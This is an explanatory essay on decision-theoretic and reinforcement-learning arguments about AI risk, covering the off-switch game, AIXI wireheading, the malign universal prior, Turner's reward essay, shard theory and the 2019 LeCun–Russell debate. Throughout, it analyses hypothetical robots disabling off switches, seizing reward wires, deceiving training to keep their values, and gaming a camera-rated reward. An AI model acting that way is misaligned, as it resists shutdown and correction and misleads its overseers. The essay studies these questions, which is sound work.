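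The trick works because this utility function ranks whole histories, including the robot's own movements. It fails if the function can rank only snapshots of the world, such as whether there is coffee on the desk. But such a function can't represent an agent that cares how the coffee got there, and the theorems don't require an AI to care only about snapshots.

Shah also considers a world without chance, in which an AI could predict everything. Most of the axioms behind expected utility concern gambles, so they would not apply there. The only remaining requirement would be that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An AI could still be dangerous in such a world, and it would be strange if that requirement were the reason.

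Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, and he doesn't conclude that AI will be safe. He also thinks a system with an explicit utility function would usually be goal-directed, since a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down. But he argues that these are claims about engineers and training, which need their own evidence.

Ronny Fernandez accepts the logic but proposes, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, that behaviour is goal-directed when a goal is the shortest way to predict it. Writing down the twitching robot's utility function requires first listing the twitches, so the function saves no effort. A goal such as "it wants coffee on the desk" saves effort because it predicts behaviour without a list of every movement. Shah had already considered and rejected a definition of this kind. Even if Fernandez's definition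 is right, we could use it only to recognize a goal-directed AI, not to judge whether to expect one.

Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) starts from a similar concession, that whether going in a circle is wasteful depends on what the traveller cares about. A tourist who pays an airline to fly abroad and pays again to come home ends up back where they started with less money, as in a money pump, but they wanted the trip. Grace nevertheless thinks coherence creates pressure towards goals, since an agent that cares about results and keeps losing them has a reason to become more consistent.

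Training could apply the same pressure from outside. If engineers score a robot on how much coffee it delivers, a robot whose goal is to go in circles will score badly, and training will change it. I find this the most convincing reply to Shah, but it relies on engineers rewarding results, which the theorem alone doesn't establish.

### What the theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the results people cite shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk choosing a dominated strategy.

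The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which has four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options, and transitivity rules out cycles like the diner's. Independence requires that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles doesn't change which one the agent prefers. People break this rule in the Allais paradox. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or bad that no change in probability could compensate for them.

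| Result | What it establishes | Why Thornley thinks it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent's preferences fit a utility function if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Savage's theorem | A similar result that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | A bookmaker can guarantee a profit from an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
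| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It constrains beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness even though it has to choose something, because it can lack a preference without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either one if a dollar is added to it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap can't be an expected-utility maximizer, because the album's utility would have to equal both the utility of the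 egg and the higher utility of the egg plus a dollar.

There is a money pump for agents like this. The owner of the egg and the dollar swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. But the owner can refuse the second swap without acting against any preference, since they don't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. If an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, this policy protects it from every money pump of this kind. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defended money-pump arguments for all four axioms in a 2022 book, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness, so Thornley's reply threatens them as well.

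A robot with a preferential gap between staying on and being off might have no reason to give up even a little coffee to stop its off switch from working. Whether anyone can train a capable agent to have and keep such gaps is a separate question.

In the comments below the post, Shah objected that Thornley defined "coherence theorem" unusually strictly. He proved a small theorem showing that an agent has no cyclic preferences if it puts a price on every possible swap and can't be money-pumped. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that avoiding cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. They ended up agreeing on nearly all the mathematics but disagreeing about whether earlier authors had made a serious mistake or merely left out an assumption.

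Yudkowsky had acknowledged in a footnote that his examples were intuitive arguments rather than proofs. He also thinks people aren't persuaded because they lack practice. Thornley quotes him as telling another researcher that, to grasp utility as he does, people would need to do exercises, such as finding ways to pump money from an inconsistent agent "a few dozen times". This is close to the strong form of the claim that training shapes views of risk, though Yudkowsky believes the training helps people see the truth. But Shah and Thornley plainly know the mathematics and don't share his conclusion. Yudkowsky could reply that knowing a theorem is different from having the intuition, but that would make his theory hard to test.

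### AIXI and the reward signal

Around 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter took the Bayesian ideal to its limit by defining an agent called AIXI. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. Before AIXI has any evidence, it gives a program that is ℓ bits long this weight:

w = 2^(−ℓ)

Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight, so simpler worlds start out more probable. Researchers call this weighting the universal prior, or the Solomonoff prior after Ray Solomonoff, who devised it for prediction. AIXI discards each program that contradicts what it has seen. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the remaining programs, assuming it will also choose well later. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and the weights depend on the programming language used. AIXI's appeal is that it defines ideal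 behaviour in any computable world, even if the designer doesn't know which one the agent is in.

For AIXI, reward is an input like any other. Suppose that two programs fit everything the coffee robot has observed. In one, reward arrives when coffee reaches the desk. In the other, reward arrives when a certain wire carries a pulse, which so far has happened only when coffee reached the desk. If the second program is ten bits longer, it has 1/1,024 of the first one's weight, which gives it a probability of about 0.1%. The robot would lose one cup's worth of reward by testing the wire, but if the second program is right, controlling the wire would bring a million extra rewards. The test's expected gain is about 975 rewards, so AIXI performs it.

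If the wire theory turns out to be correct, the robot no longer has a reason to bother with coffee. It has a reason to guard the wire instead, because engineers who might come to fix it threaten its future reward. This is the standard argument that an AIXI-like agent would seize control of its reward signal, a behavior often called wireheading.

Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher, proposed having the agent judge any change to itself by the standards it had before the change. A robot with a utility function about coffee can foresee that pulsing the wire won't put coffee on the desk, so it has no reason to do it. But the remedy doesn't solve the planner's problem, because the robot might still disable its off switch to protect the coffee.

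AIXI is also an awkward model of a machine that resists shutdown. Hutter's definition puts the agent outside the world it reasons about, like someone playing a video game, so it can't properly represent the fact that it runs on a computer that somebody could unplug. A researcher who uses AIXI as a model of advanced AI will naturally worry about the reward signal, but may have to consider resistance to shutdown separately.

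### Hostile reasoners in the prior

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, found a stranger problem in the universal prior. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* recounts his argument, from a 2016 blog post, that the prior may be "malign". Some short programs simulate entire universes with simple laws. Intelligent beings evolve in some of those universes, and a few want influence beyond their own world. They realize that an agent somewhere may be using the universal prior to make important decisions, so they arrange for part of their universe to output exactly what that agent has been seeing.

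The program that contains the beings now predicts the agent's observations perfectly, so the agent keeps giving it weight. When the agent faces a decision that matters to the beings, they change the program's output. The agent trusts the program by then, so it acts on a false prediction.

The honest program may not be much simpler than the hostile one, because it has to specify more than the laws of physics. It also has to specify where in its universe the data come from, such as a particular camera in a particular office, which could take many bits. The hostile beings can concentrate on imitating the kinds of data that important decisions depend on, which may take fewer bits to specify. If the honest program took 1,000 bits and the hostile one 990, the hostile one would have 1,024 times the weight. No observation before the betrayal could change that ratio, because both programs predict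 the same things until then. The structure resembles Hubinger and colleagues' deceptive alignment, with a list of all possible programs in place of a training process.

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* sets out a natural objection, then partly retreats from it. If the universal prior is the right way to reason, then its conclusions are the right conclusions. On this view, an ideal reasoner is being realistic, and has not been attacked, when it takes seriously the possibility that it is inside a simulation run by people who intend to interfere. We should take that possibility seriously too.

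Other people who work with the same prior are unmoved by the argument. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* says that it never made sense to its writer. One of the follow-ups listed there, by Charlie Steiner, accepts in its title that the prior is malign and adds that "It's not a big deal." I think the argument has little bearing on present systems, which have nowhere near enough computation to simulate universes full of schemers. But it is a good example of a threat that people would be unlikely to think of without learning this formalism.

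### The off-switch game

The same mathematics can also lead a robot to leave its off switch alone. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed, the robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or tell her its plan and let her decide.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. She knows its actual value and will use the switch only if the action is bad.

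| The robot's choice | Action worth +10 (probability 0.6) | Action worth −10 (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than the next best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always makes the right decision, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. This is because her decision gives the robot free information, which can't hurt an ideal decision maker.

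This robot differs from the planner that pressed the button mostly in how it models the person. The planner treated its 1% chance of being switched off as a random hazard, like being struck by lightning. If the person in the game switched the robot off at random half the time, deferring would be worth only half of 2, or 1, and the robot would do better to act without asking. To defer, the robot must be uncertain about her wishes and also believe that her decision depends on them.

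### When deference fails

The value of deferring depends on how often the person makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring in the example is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting alone only if she is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 9 and deferring 9.5 − 10e, so deferring would be better only if she were wrong less than 5% of the time. In this simple version of the game, a robot that leans towards acting will defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

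A robot that is completely certain therefore has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes a mistake. Sometimes we want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But an overconfident robot might treat all of us the same way.

They also derived a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

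Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Δ is the robot's incentive to defer, π′ is how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value to her rises, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first term is what the robot gains because her interventions aren't random, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if they were random.

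Making robots as uncertain as possible would be a mistake, because a robot with no idea what anyone wants is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty reduces a robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. Uncertainty also tends to shrink as a robot learns. If a very capable robot defers to people only because it doesn't know what they want, it may have little incentive to defer after watching them for years.

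The person is also the robot's only source of information in this game. Suppose she is wrong 10% of the time, so that deferring is worth 5. If the robot could instead disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action is good, and then decide, that would be worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this as an important limitation. A mistaken prior is another danger. If the robot gives zero probability to the action being harmful, seeing the person reach for the switch will never change that probability.

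Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the person's move as a message about her preferences and considers people who can't compare all their options. The gaps Thornley discusses are then in the person's preferences rather than the robot's. If she has no preference between the egg and the album, the robot can't assume that the one she picked is better for her.

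Researchers disagree about how promising this approach is. It requires a robot whose goal really is the person's good, and giving a robot that goal is a large part of what people worried about AI don't know how to do. The result is still a serious counterexample to the idea that expected-utility maximizers must resist shutdown. Yoshua Bengio has since made Bayesian uncertainty central to a design for safe AI.

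### How much pessimism the theory supports

Even an AI with goals that conflict with ours might do better by cooperating. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that Omohundro's drives are less threatening when an AI isn't confident of winning a conflict. Suppose an AI values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and peaceful cooperation at 40. It should fight only if its chance of winning is above 40%. Raising the value of cooperation to 80 raises that threshold to 80%. This is alarming if the AI is sure to win and fairly comforting if it isn't, but we can't use decision theory to determine which kind of AI we will face.

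Bayesian decision theory seems to determine which questions its users ask more than how pessimistic their answers are. They ask what the agent values, what it believes about the person with the off switch, and whether it expects to get its way. Omohundro and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask these questions in nearly the same language but reach very different conclusions about the off switch. Someone who knew only that a researcher had trained in this tradition could probably guess that they would describe AI risk in terms of utility functions and priors, but would have much more trouble guessing how worried they were. This evidence comes from a small group of people who chose to write about AI safety, few of whom think the danger is negligible. Bayesian statisticians who have never thought about AI safety might be a better test.

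## What model-free reinforcement learning implies about reward and goals

Unlike the planner and the Bayesian robot, a model-free training algorithm can't work out what the button does before the robot touches it. The algorithm makes the robot more or less likely to repeat what it has already done, so whether the robot learns to disable its off switch depends heavily on which actions it happened to try.

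### One policy-gradient update

Suppose a robot chooses between two actions, A and B. Its policy stores a number for each action, called a preference, and converts the preferences a and b into probabilities:

P(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Both preferences start at 0, so the robot picks each action half the time. Only the gap between the preferences affects how often it picks each action, so adding 1,000 to every preference would change nothing (an example from course notes at McGill University).

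The robot tries A and earns a reward of 1. Under the update rule in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, the preference for the chosen action rises by the product of the learning rate, the reward, and 1 minus the action's probability. With a learning rate of 0.1, that is 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05. The preference for B falls by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5, which is also 0.05. The probability of A is now e^0.05 / (e^0.05 + e^−0.05), or about 0.525. If the robot tries A again and earns another 1, the probability rises to about 0.549. A reward of 0 would have left the preferences and probabilities unchanged.

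Engineers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average so far, so that only better-than-usual results make an action more likely. The example sets the baseline to zero. Either way, the reward enters the calculation only as a multiplier. The robot doesn't need to observe it, predict it or store any information about it.

Now let A be pressing the button that disables the off switch, and suppose the untrained robot would press it once in a million deliveries. Over 100,000 training deliveries, there is a 90% chance that it never presses the button. If it presses once and earns a reward of 1, its chance of pressing next time rises from 1 in a million to about 1.2 in a million. But each delivery without a press slightly lowers that chance, and a million such deliveries almost cancel out the increase from the one press.

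What is left is the real advantage of pressing, which was about 0.009 in the one-cup example. If p is the robot's current chance of pressing, the gap between the two preferences grows on average by this much per delivery:

2 × 0.1 × p × (1 − p) × 0.009

| Chance of pressing at the start | Deliveries before the robot presses half the time |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 7,400 |
| 1 in 100 | about 60,000 |
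| 1 in a million | about 560 million |

These figures are based on the average update. A single training run would be noisier and could by chance settle on not pressing. A planner with an accurate model would press on its first delivery.

The robot could still start pressing the button without practice. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so a robot that has earned rewards by pressing lift buttons may start to press other buttons too. Engineers can also make it explore more, which moves it up the table.

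### Turner's two claims

The best-known argument from this way of thinking is Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner, who had led the work on the power-seeking theorem, claims that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also claims that reward is not a kind of utility function, which would rank outcomes. Instead, reward changes the network, or in his phrase "chisels cognitive grooves" into it.

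He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to the reverse. An example is someone who would rather have the reward of eating pizza than the pizza itself. The definition concerns behaviour, so an agent can meet it without searching for reward or representing it explicitly. A coffee robot would meet it by sending a pulse down its reward wire instead of bringing the coffee from the kitchen.

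In September 2023 Turner added a note saying that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, including REINFORCE and PPO. REINFORCE works much like the example above, and PPO is a later relative that developers have used to train language models. Turner has since said that the note describes what the essay analysed and that the essay's lesson applies more widely.

His main example is a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin. An engineer presses a reward button whenever it succeeds. Because the network is processing rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, the updates strengthen whatever recognizes and moves rubbish. Later the robot learns that the button exists. It has never been rewarded for seizing the button, so training has given it no motive to do so. A clever robot might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about buttons and leave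 rubbish on the floor.

A trainer also needn't value the thing they reward. Replying to a question about *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, Turner describes teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer doesn't want the dog to end up with slightly raised front paws, but rewards it for lifting them slightly because this helps it learn to stand.

Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms converge on the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these proofs depend on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every possible action. If the proofs applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine rewarding enough would eventually travel across the world to get it. But many people avoid addiction by never trying the drug, and a robot that tried every action would soon break itself.

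### Does training select for wanting reward?

Paul Christiano made the most direct objection in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that gradient descent tends to produce policies that earn more reward. A network that chooses actions because it expects reward will usually outscore one that just tries to complete the task, so over time training should favour the first.

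Turner had considered a version of this in his essay. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching the goal and reaching red things as strongly as getting reward. He added that evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim. Christiano thought human psychology was weak evidence, since human brains seem to do a lot besides reinforcement learning.

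He also replied that the robot would learn to value the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in training, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Steve Byrnes suggested that the match might not need to be perfect, because an agent that already cares about its task may avoid situations where task and reward differ, just as he avoids highly addictive drugs. Lukas Finnveden doubted that this would work if the mismatches were small and constant. For example, if people rate the coffee robot's work, it can almost always get a slightly higher rating by thinking about what would earn one.

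In the button formula, a behaviour grows at a rate that depends on how often the agent already does it and how much extra reward it brings. Turner stresses how rarely an agent early in training acts for the sake of reward, while Christiano stresses the extra reward it could get by doing so. Nobody knows either quantity for a large network, and a long training run could magnify a small advantage.

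Wei Dai described how an agent might start to act for the sake of reward. In his example, engineers include the reward among a robot's inputs. The robot, being curious, notices that this number varies with its behaviour and wonders whether to try to increase it. It might decide against this at first, but a slight change to its network would reverse the decision and bring in more reward, so training would push in that direction.

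Quintin Pope, Turner's main collaborator on these ideas, answered that policy gradients don't look ahead like this, because there is nothing to reinforce if the robot never decides in favour. Matthew Gray thought a gradient towards caring about reward would exist anyway, and that an agent that once tried to pursue reward would probably develop a lasting drive for it. Oliver Sourbut agreed with Pope that training can reinforce an untried action only as a side effect of generalization. But he pointed out that reinforcement learning algorithms are largely designed to explore enough, and he wasn't confident that such simple methods would be the ones to reach general AI.

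### AIXI and AlphaZero

Planners such as AIXI are a more serious exception. Hubinger pointed out that anyone who had AIXI could use it to build a reward maximizer directly. Turner agrees about AIXI because it is defined to maximize reward, but he doesn't expect anyone to reach general AI that way.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games such as chess and Go by playing against itself, is a harder case. Its network estimates how promising each position is, and the program uses those estimates to search through possible continuations before every move. In a later discussion, the writer Gwern Branwen mocked treating such systems as annoying exceptions, as if no advanced AI would ever plan or search.

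Turner replied that reward isn't AlphaZero's optimization target either. Training uses the reward to shape the network's estimates, and the search then follows those estimates, which may have come to track something that used to correlate with reward, such as capturing pieces. He would agree with Branwen if most of the system's power came from searching directly for reward.

Branwen answered that the network is only a shortcut for the search. A deep enough search reaches the ends of games, where the rules determine the reward, so errors in the network's estimates no longer matter. He pointed out that such programs, when ahead, will sacrifice pieces or territory to make victory safer, because a narrow win earns the same reward as a large one.

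Each of them could be right about AlphaZero, depending on how deeply it searches. A program that looks three moves ahead relies mostly on its learned estimates, while one that could search to the end of every game would rely on the rules. Turner suspects the answer depends on how much of a system's computation goes into search while it runs. Board games are also a poor test of his definition because winning and being rewarded are the same event, so even perfect play wouldn't show which one AlphaZero was pursuing.

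### Networks that have read about reward

Turner answered a question about whether a young agent might think about reward by asking why it would do so any more than it would think about the colour of the walls. Nobody expects a robot that always puts rubbish away in a blue room to start cleaning for the sake of blue walls. In 2022 Turner said he had not yet analysed what happens when developers train a network on human text and then apply reinforcement learning.

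Turner conceded in 2025 that he had overlooked how much text about rewards, tests and grades a language model is trained on before reinforcement learning begins. The model may therefore already have thoughts about earning reward, which reinforcement learning can strengthen. This is especially plausible when the reward comes from human ratings. Such a model starts much nearer the top of the table than the robot that presses a button once in a million deliveries. Turner thinks experiments should settle the question, and researchers have since observed some reward-seeking in language models.

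### Who thought that reward was the goal

Turner writes in *Reward is not the optimization target* that he did a PhD on reinforcement learning theory and still believed that agents optimize reward. The standard textbook he quotes defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". His history doesn't fit the idea that researchers simply absorb a picture of agents from the formalism they train in. If they did, specialists in model-free learning should have been the first to see reward as he does now.

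One researcher who was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, from 2017 to 2021 recalls that most people there had programmed reinforcement learning algorithms from scratch and could see from the update rule that reward acts as a weight on past behaviour. The researcher thinks the confusion about reward arose because optimal agents are easier to reason about and because many of the most impressive systems of the time, such as AlphaGo, did search for high-value actions.

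People with the same formal training reached both conclusions, which counts against a simple version of the claim that training shapes views of risk. A more complicated version might still be true. Someone who proves theorems about optimal policies works mostly with the quantity to be maximized, while someone who fixes broken training runs spends more time watching what the updates do. They could develop different intuitions from the same formalism, though nobody seems to have tested this.

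Some of the dispute is about wording. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, proposed separating what the training algorithm optimizes from what the trained policy optimizes, and predicted that most reinforcement learning researchers would then give sensible answers. Chris van Merwijk, one of Hubinger's co-authors on the mesa-optimizers paper, thought the paper had already made the essay's basic point. Turner replied that people who told him it was obvious went on making the mistake. He also describes a workshop talk in which Yoshua Bengio seemed to present trained agents as reward maximizers and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. One commenter suspected the two had been talking about different things, but only Turner's account of the exchange is available.

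The reviewer Olli Järviniemi ranked the essay among the best of its year, then withdrew his endorsement, and later restored it. He explained that he had withdrawn it because he felt unsure about the details of the algorithms and deferred to people who disagreed with Turner. When he restored it, he added that he considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely and that the essay is compatible with this. He objects to treating reward maximization as true by definition. His account is only one case, but it is unusually frank about social influence on a technical opinion.

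### Shard theory

If reward doesn't give an agent a goal, something else has to explain what the agent cares about. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes Turner and Pope's proposed explanation of human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", which they call shards. When someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. After enough smiles, the person has a shard for friendship, which influences their decisions when friends are around and may have little effect when they are filling in a tax return.

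A coffee robot might have one shard that is active near full cups, another near thick carpets, and a third that moves it out of people's way. Its behavior would depend on which shards its surroundings activate, so no single utility function would describe it well. In Turner and Pope's account, shards influence which plans an agent considers and chooses. They mostly concern things in the agent's picture of the world, such as juice or friends, rather than reward itself. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* adds that in a large network some shards may be intelligent enough to negotiate with one another.

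Following this theory, Turner would look for a sequence of rewards that builds good values in an AI, even if maximizing those rewards would be a disaster. A common plan among engineers is instead to write a reward function that captures exactly what people want, and then get the AI to care about nothing else. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarizes an essay in which Turner argues that every step of this plan contains an unnecessary difficulty or assumption.

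Critics point out that shard theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. Some also doubt that its account of values would hold for a very general AI. As developers train a system on more kinds of tasks, fewer things correlate with reward across all of them, so the system becomes more likely to pursue reward itself. Others object that many human attitudes are partly heritable, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that derives values from experience. Turner replies that genes could influence how the brain learns without specifying what it will value.

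### Direct and amortised optimization

Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried to explain why researchers with these different pictures talk past each other. Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) borrows a distinction from Bayesian statistics. A direct optimizer works out a fresh answer to each problem. Faced with a situation x, it looks for the action a with the highest score:

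a* = argmax over a of U(x, a)

An amortised optimizer learns from many earlier problems and their solutions. Training finds the parameters φ that make a function f match those solutions as closely as possible:

φ* = argmin over φ of Σ L(f(xᵢ; φ), aᵢ)

Here L measures the distance between the function's output for problem xᵢ and the known solution aᵢ. After training, the robot handles a new situation x by calculating f(x; φ*), without searching. Training takes a lot of computation, but the robot can reuse the trained function in every later situation. Reinforcement learning has no list of correct solutions to train on, so model-free methods use reward to improve the function.

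Millidge classes AIXI and tree search as direct optimizers, and Q-learning and policy gradients as amortised ones. With more computation, a direct optimizer can search further and may do something unlike anything it has done before, while an amortised optimizer gets closer to the pattern in its training data. A pure search program needs only the rules and a great deal of computing power to play chess well, whereas an amortised player might need to learn from millions of games.

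He concludes that amortised agents are probably much safer and less likely to gain abilities suddenly. On his reading, Yudkowsky worries about a direct optimizer of unlimited power, while shard theory describes amortised agents. He expects general AI to combine the two but to be mostly amortised, as people seem to be, acting from habit in familiar situations and planning when a problem is new and important. This is less reassuring if the data includes patterns of people scheming and planning, because an agent that imitates those patterns better isn't obviously safer.

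### What this means for mesa-optimizers

In these terms, a mesa-optimizer is a direct optimizer that has formed inside an amortised one. Millidge thinks this could happen when search is the network's best way to find the right answers. He considered search difficult within a single pass through the networks of 2022, because each pass had a fixed length and tree search needs repetition and branching. He expected scratchpads or external memory to make search easier, and he already saw step-by-step prompting as a basic form of planning. His point about single passes, like Vendrov's similar argument, is less reassuring now that models reason at length before they act.

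Under shard theory, an agent early in training should have a collection of situational habits with no single objective behind them. That may change later, because Turner and Pope expect the shards that plan ahead to gain influence over the others. For example, someone who cares about their health can walk home by a route that avoids the sweet shop, so their liking for sweets is never triggered. If planning shards prevailed in this way often enough, the agent could end up much like a mesa-optimizer, with an objective that is a compromise among the remaining shards. Turner has since become less interested in this possibility. In a retrospective comment, he said that he no longer expects policy networks to become agents by themselves, and that the most important systems will probably be language models that people equip with tools.

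The two traditions even imply different strategies for a scheming agent. Suppose an agent likes raspberries but knows that eating blueberries would earn more reward. In Hubinger and colleagues' account of deceptive alignment, it eats the blueberries so that training won't change its tastes, whereas in Turner and Byrnes's account, it avoids them so that it doesn't acquire a taste for them.

Byrnes traced the difference to the kind of training each side had in mind. Hubinger and colleagues were mostly picturing model-free learning with an update after each episode, which he compares to evolution. In that kind of learning, a policy that scores well survives as a whole, along with whatever it values. Byrnes was picturing a model-based agent that learns continuously, as a person does during their life, so each reward can change what it wants next. The choice of formalism here leads to a specific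 prediction about how an AI would behave.

### The dangers that remain

The red-object argument in Turner's essay is also a reason to expect goal misgeneralization, so none of this shows that AI is safe. The robot may learn to pursue red things, as Barnett's lunar lander did, and its reward record will look perfect until someone paints the goal blue. If shard theory is right, this seems normal, because an agent's values would depend on what happened to accompany reward early in training.

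Training can also reinforce cheating in an agent that doesn't seek reward. In one well-known case, people watched a robot gripper on camera and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera. It could learn this without understanding what a camera or a reward was, by stumbling on the trick and being rewarded for it. The coffee robot could learn in the same way to deliver an empty cup with the lid on. Whoever designs the reward still has to notice such tricks before training reinforces them.

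An agent that doesn't want reward may still want power. In a footnote to the rubbish example, Pope says the robot would probably try to control the reward button to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values. Turner reasons similarly that an intelligent agent would refuse to rewire itself. But an agent that protects its values from a reward button has the same reason to protect them from engineers who want to correct a mistake. Byrnes was glad that agents might avoid wireheading, but "very unhappy" that they might lock in their values before programmers had got them right.

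The argument that training won't reinforce pressing a reward button the agent has never pressed also no longer applies if the trained network learns to plan, or if engineers attach a planner to it. Byrnes's threat model concerns model-based agents of this kind.

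## LeCun, Russell and Bengio on whether objectives make machines dangerous

Most of the arguments so far come from people who work on AI safety, but in 2019 some researchers better known for building AI had the same argument on Facebook. It began when Yann LeCun posted "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written for *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that intelligence does not produce such a drive any more than horns do. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange that followed.

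### The 2019 exchange

A commenter named Elliot Olds objected that an AI told to make money on the stock market would resist shutdown without any drive to dominate, because it can't make money while it is off. Stuart Russell then gave a version of his coffee robot example in which the robot has a button that switches off a person. He said the robot would press the button however small the chance that the person would otherwise switch the robot off, and called this "a simple mathematical observation".

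Strictly, this is true only if pressing has no downside for the robot, because even a short delay can outweigh a small enough risk. Nobody in the exchange raised this point, and it would have changed little, because Russell needed only one example of a robot that resists shutdown without a survival instinct.

The replies he did get mostly left the mathematics alone:

| Reply | What it disputes |
|---|---|
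| LeCun: once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to stay on | Nothing in the calculation, which concerns the time before delivery |
| LeCun: only "unbelievably stupid" designers would leave out safeguards | Whether anyone would write that reward function |
| LeCun: designers would keep a way to add terms to the objective later | Whether anyone would build a robot they couldn't correct |
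| LeCun: any machine is open to physical attack, and a specialized machine could defeat it | Whether the robot could get away with it |
| Zador: attacking people is risky, so it wouldn't be the optimal plan | The mathematics, but for a different environment from Russell's |
| LeCun: instrumental subgoals are much weaker than built-in drives | Whether real agents behave like optimal ones |

Zador came closest to disputing the calculation. He thought a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect them. His objection holds if the model includes that risk. In the one-cup example, a 2% chance that somebody stopped the robot in response would cut the value of pressing from 0.994 to 0.974, below the 0.985 for going straight for the coffee. But Russell's office example did not include retaliation, and he replied that Zador was denying that 2 + 2 =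 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3.

Zador then compared the robot's plan to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural answer. He had already suggested that an all-powerful robot would have other options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. In Zador's force field example, the robot is less likely to kill anyone, but it still resists shutdown.

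LeCun mainly argued that safeguards are easy to include, and he compared leaving them out to building cars without brakes. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, agreed that it would be odd to build a coffee-fetching robot without teaching it that coffee isn't worth a life, but she called giving machines human values an unsolved research problem. Richard Mallah answered that there are too many caveats to list, and that companies have strong financial reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

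Facebook, where LeCun worked, became a test case. LeCun said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective, while LeCun saw it as an unremarkable case of people noticing a side effect and correcting it. The facts fit both readings, but they can't show whether there would be time to correct a mistake with a much more powerful system.

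Yoshua Bengio tried to mediate. He suggested that a 99.9% chance of solving the problem of misaligned values might satisfy LeCun and Zador but would not satisfy Russell. If so, the two sides could agree about the probability and still disagree about what to do, because a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives. Bengio also warned that someone greedy for power might deliberately release a dangerous AI, a danger the others had mostly ignored.

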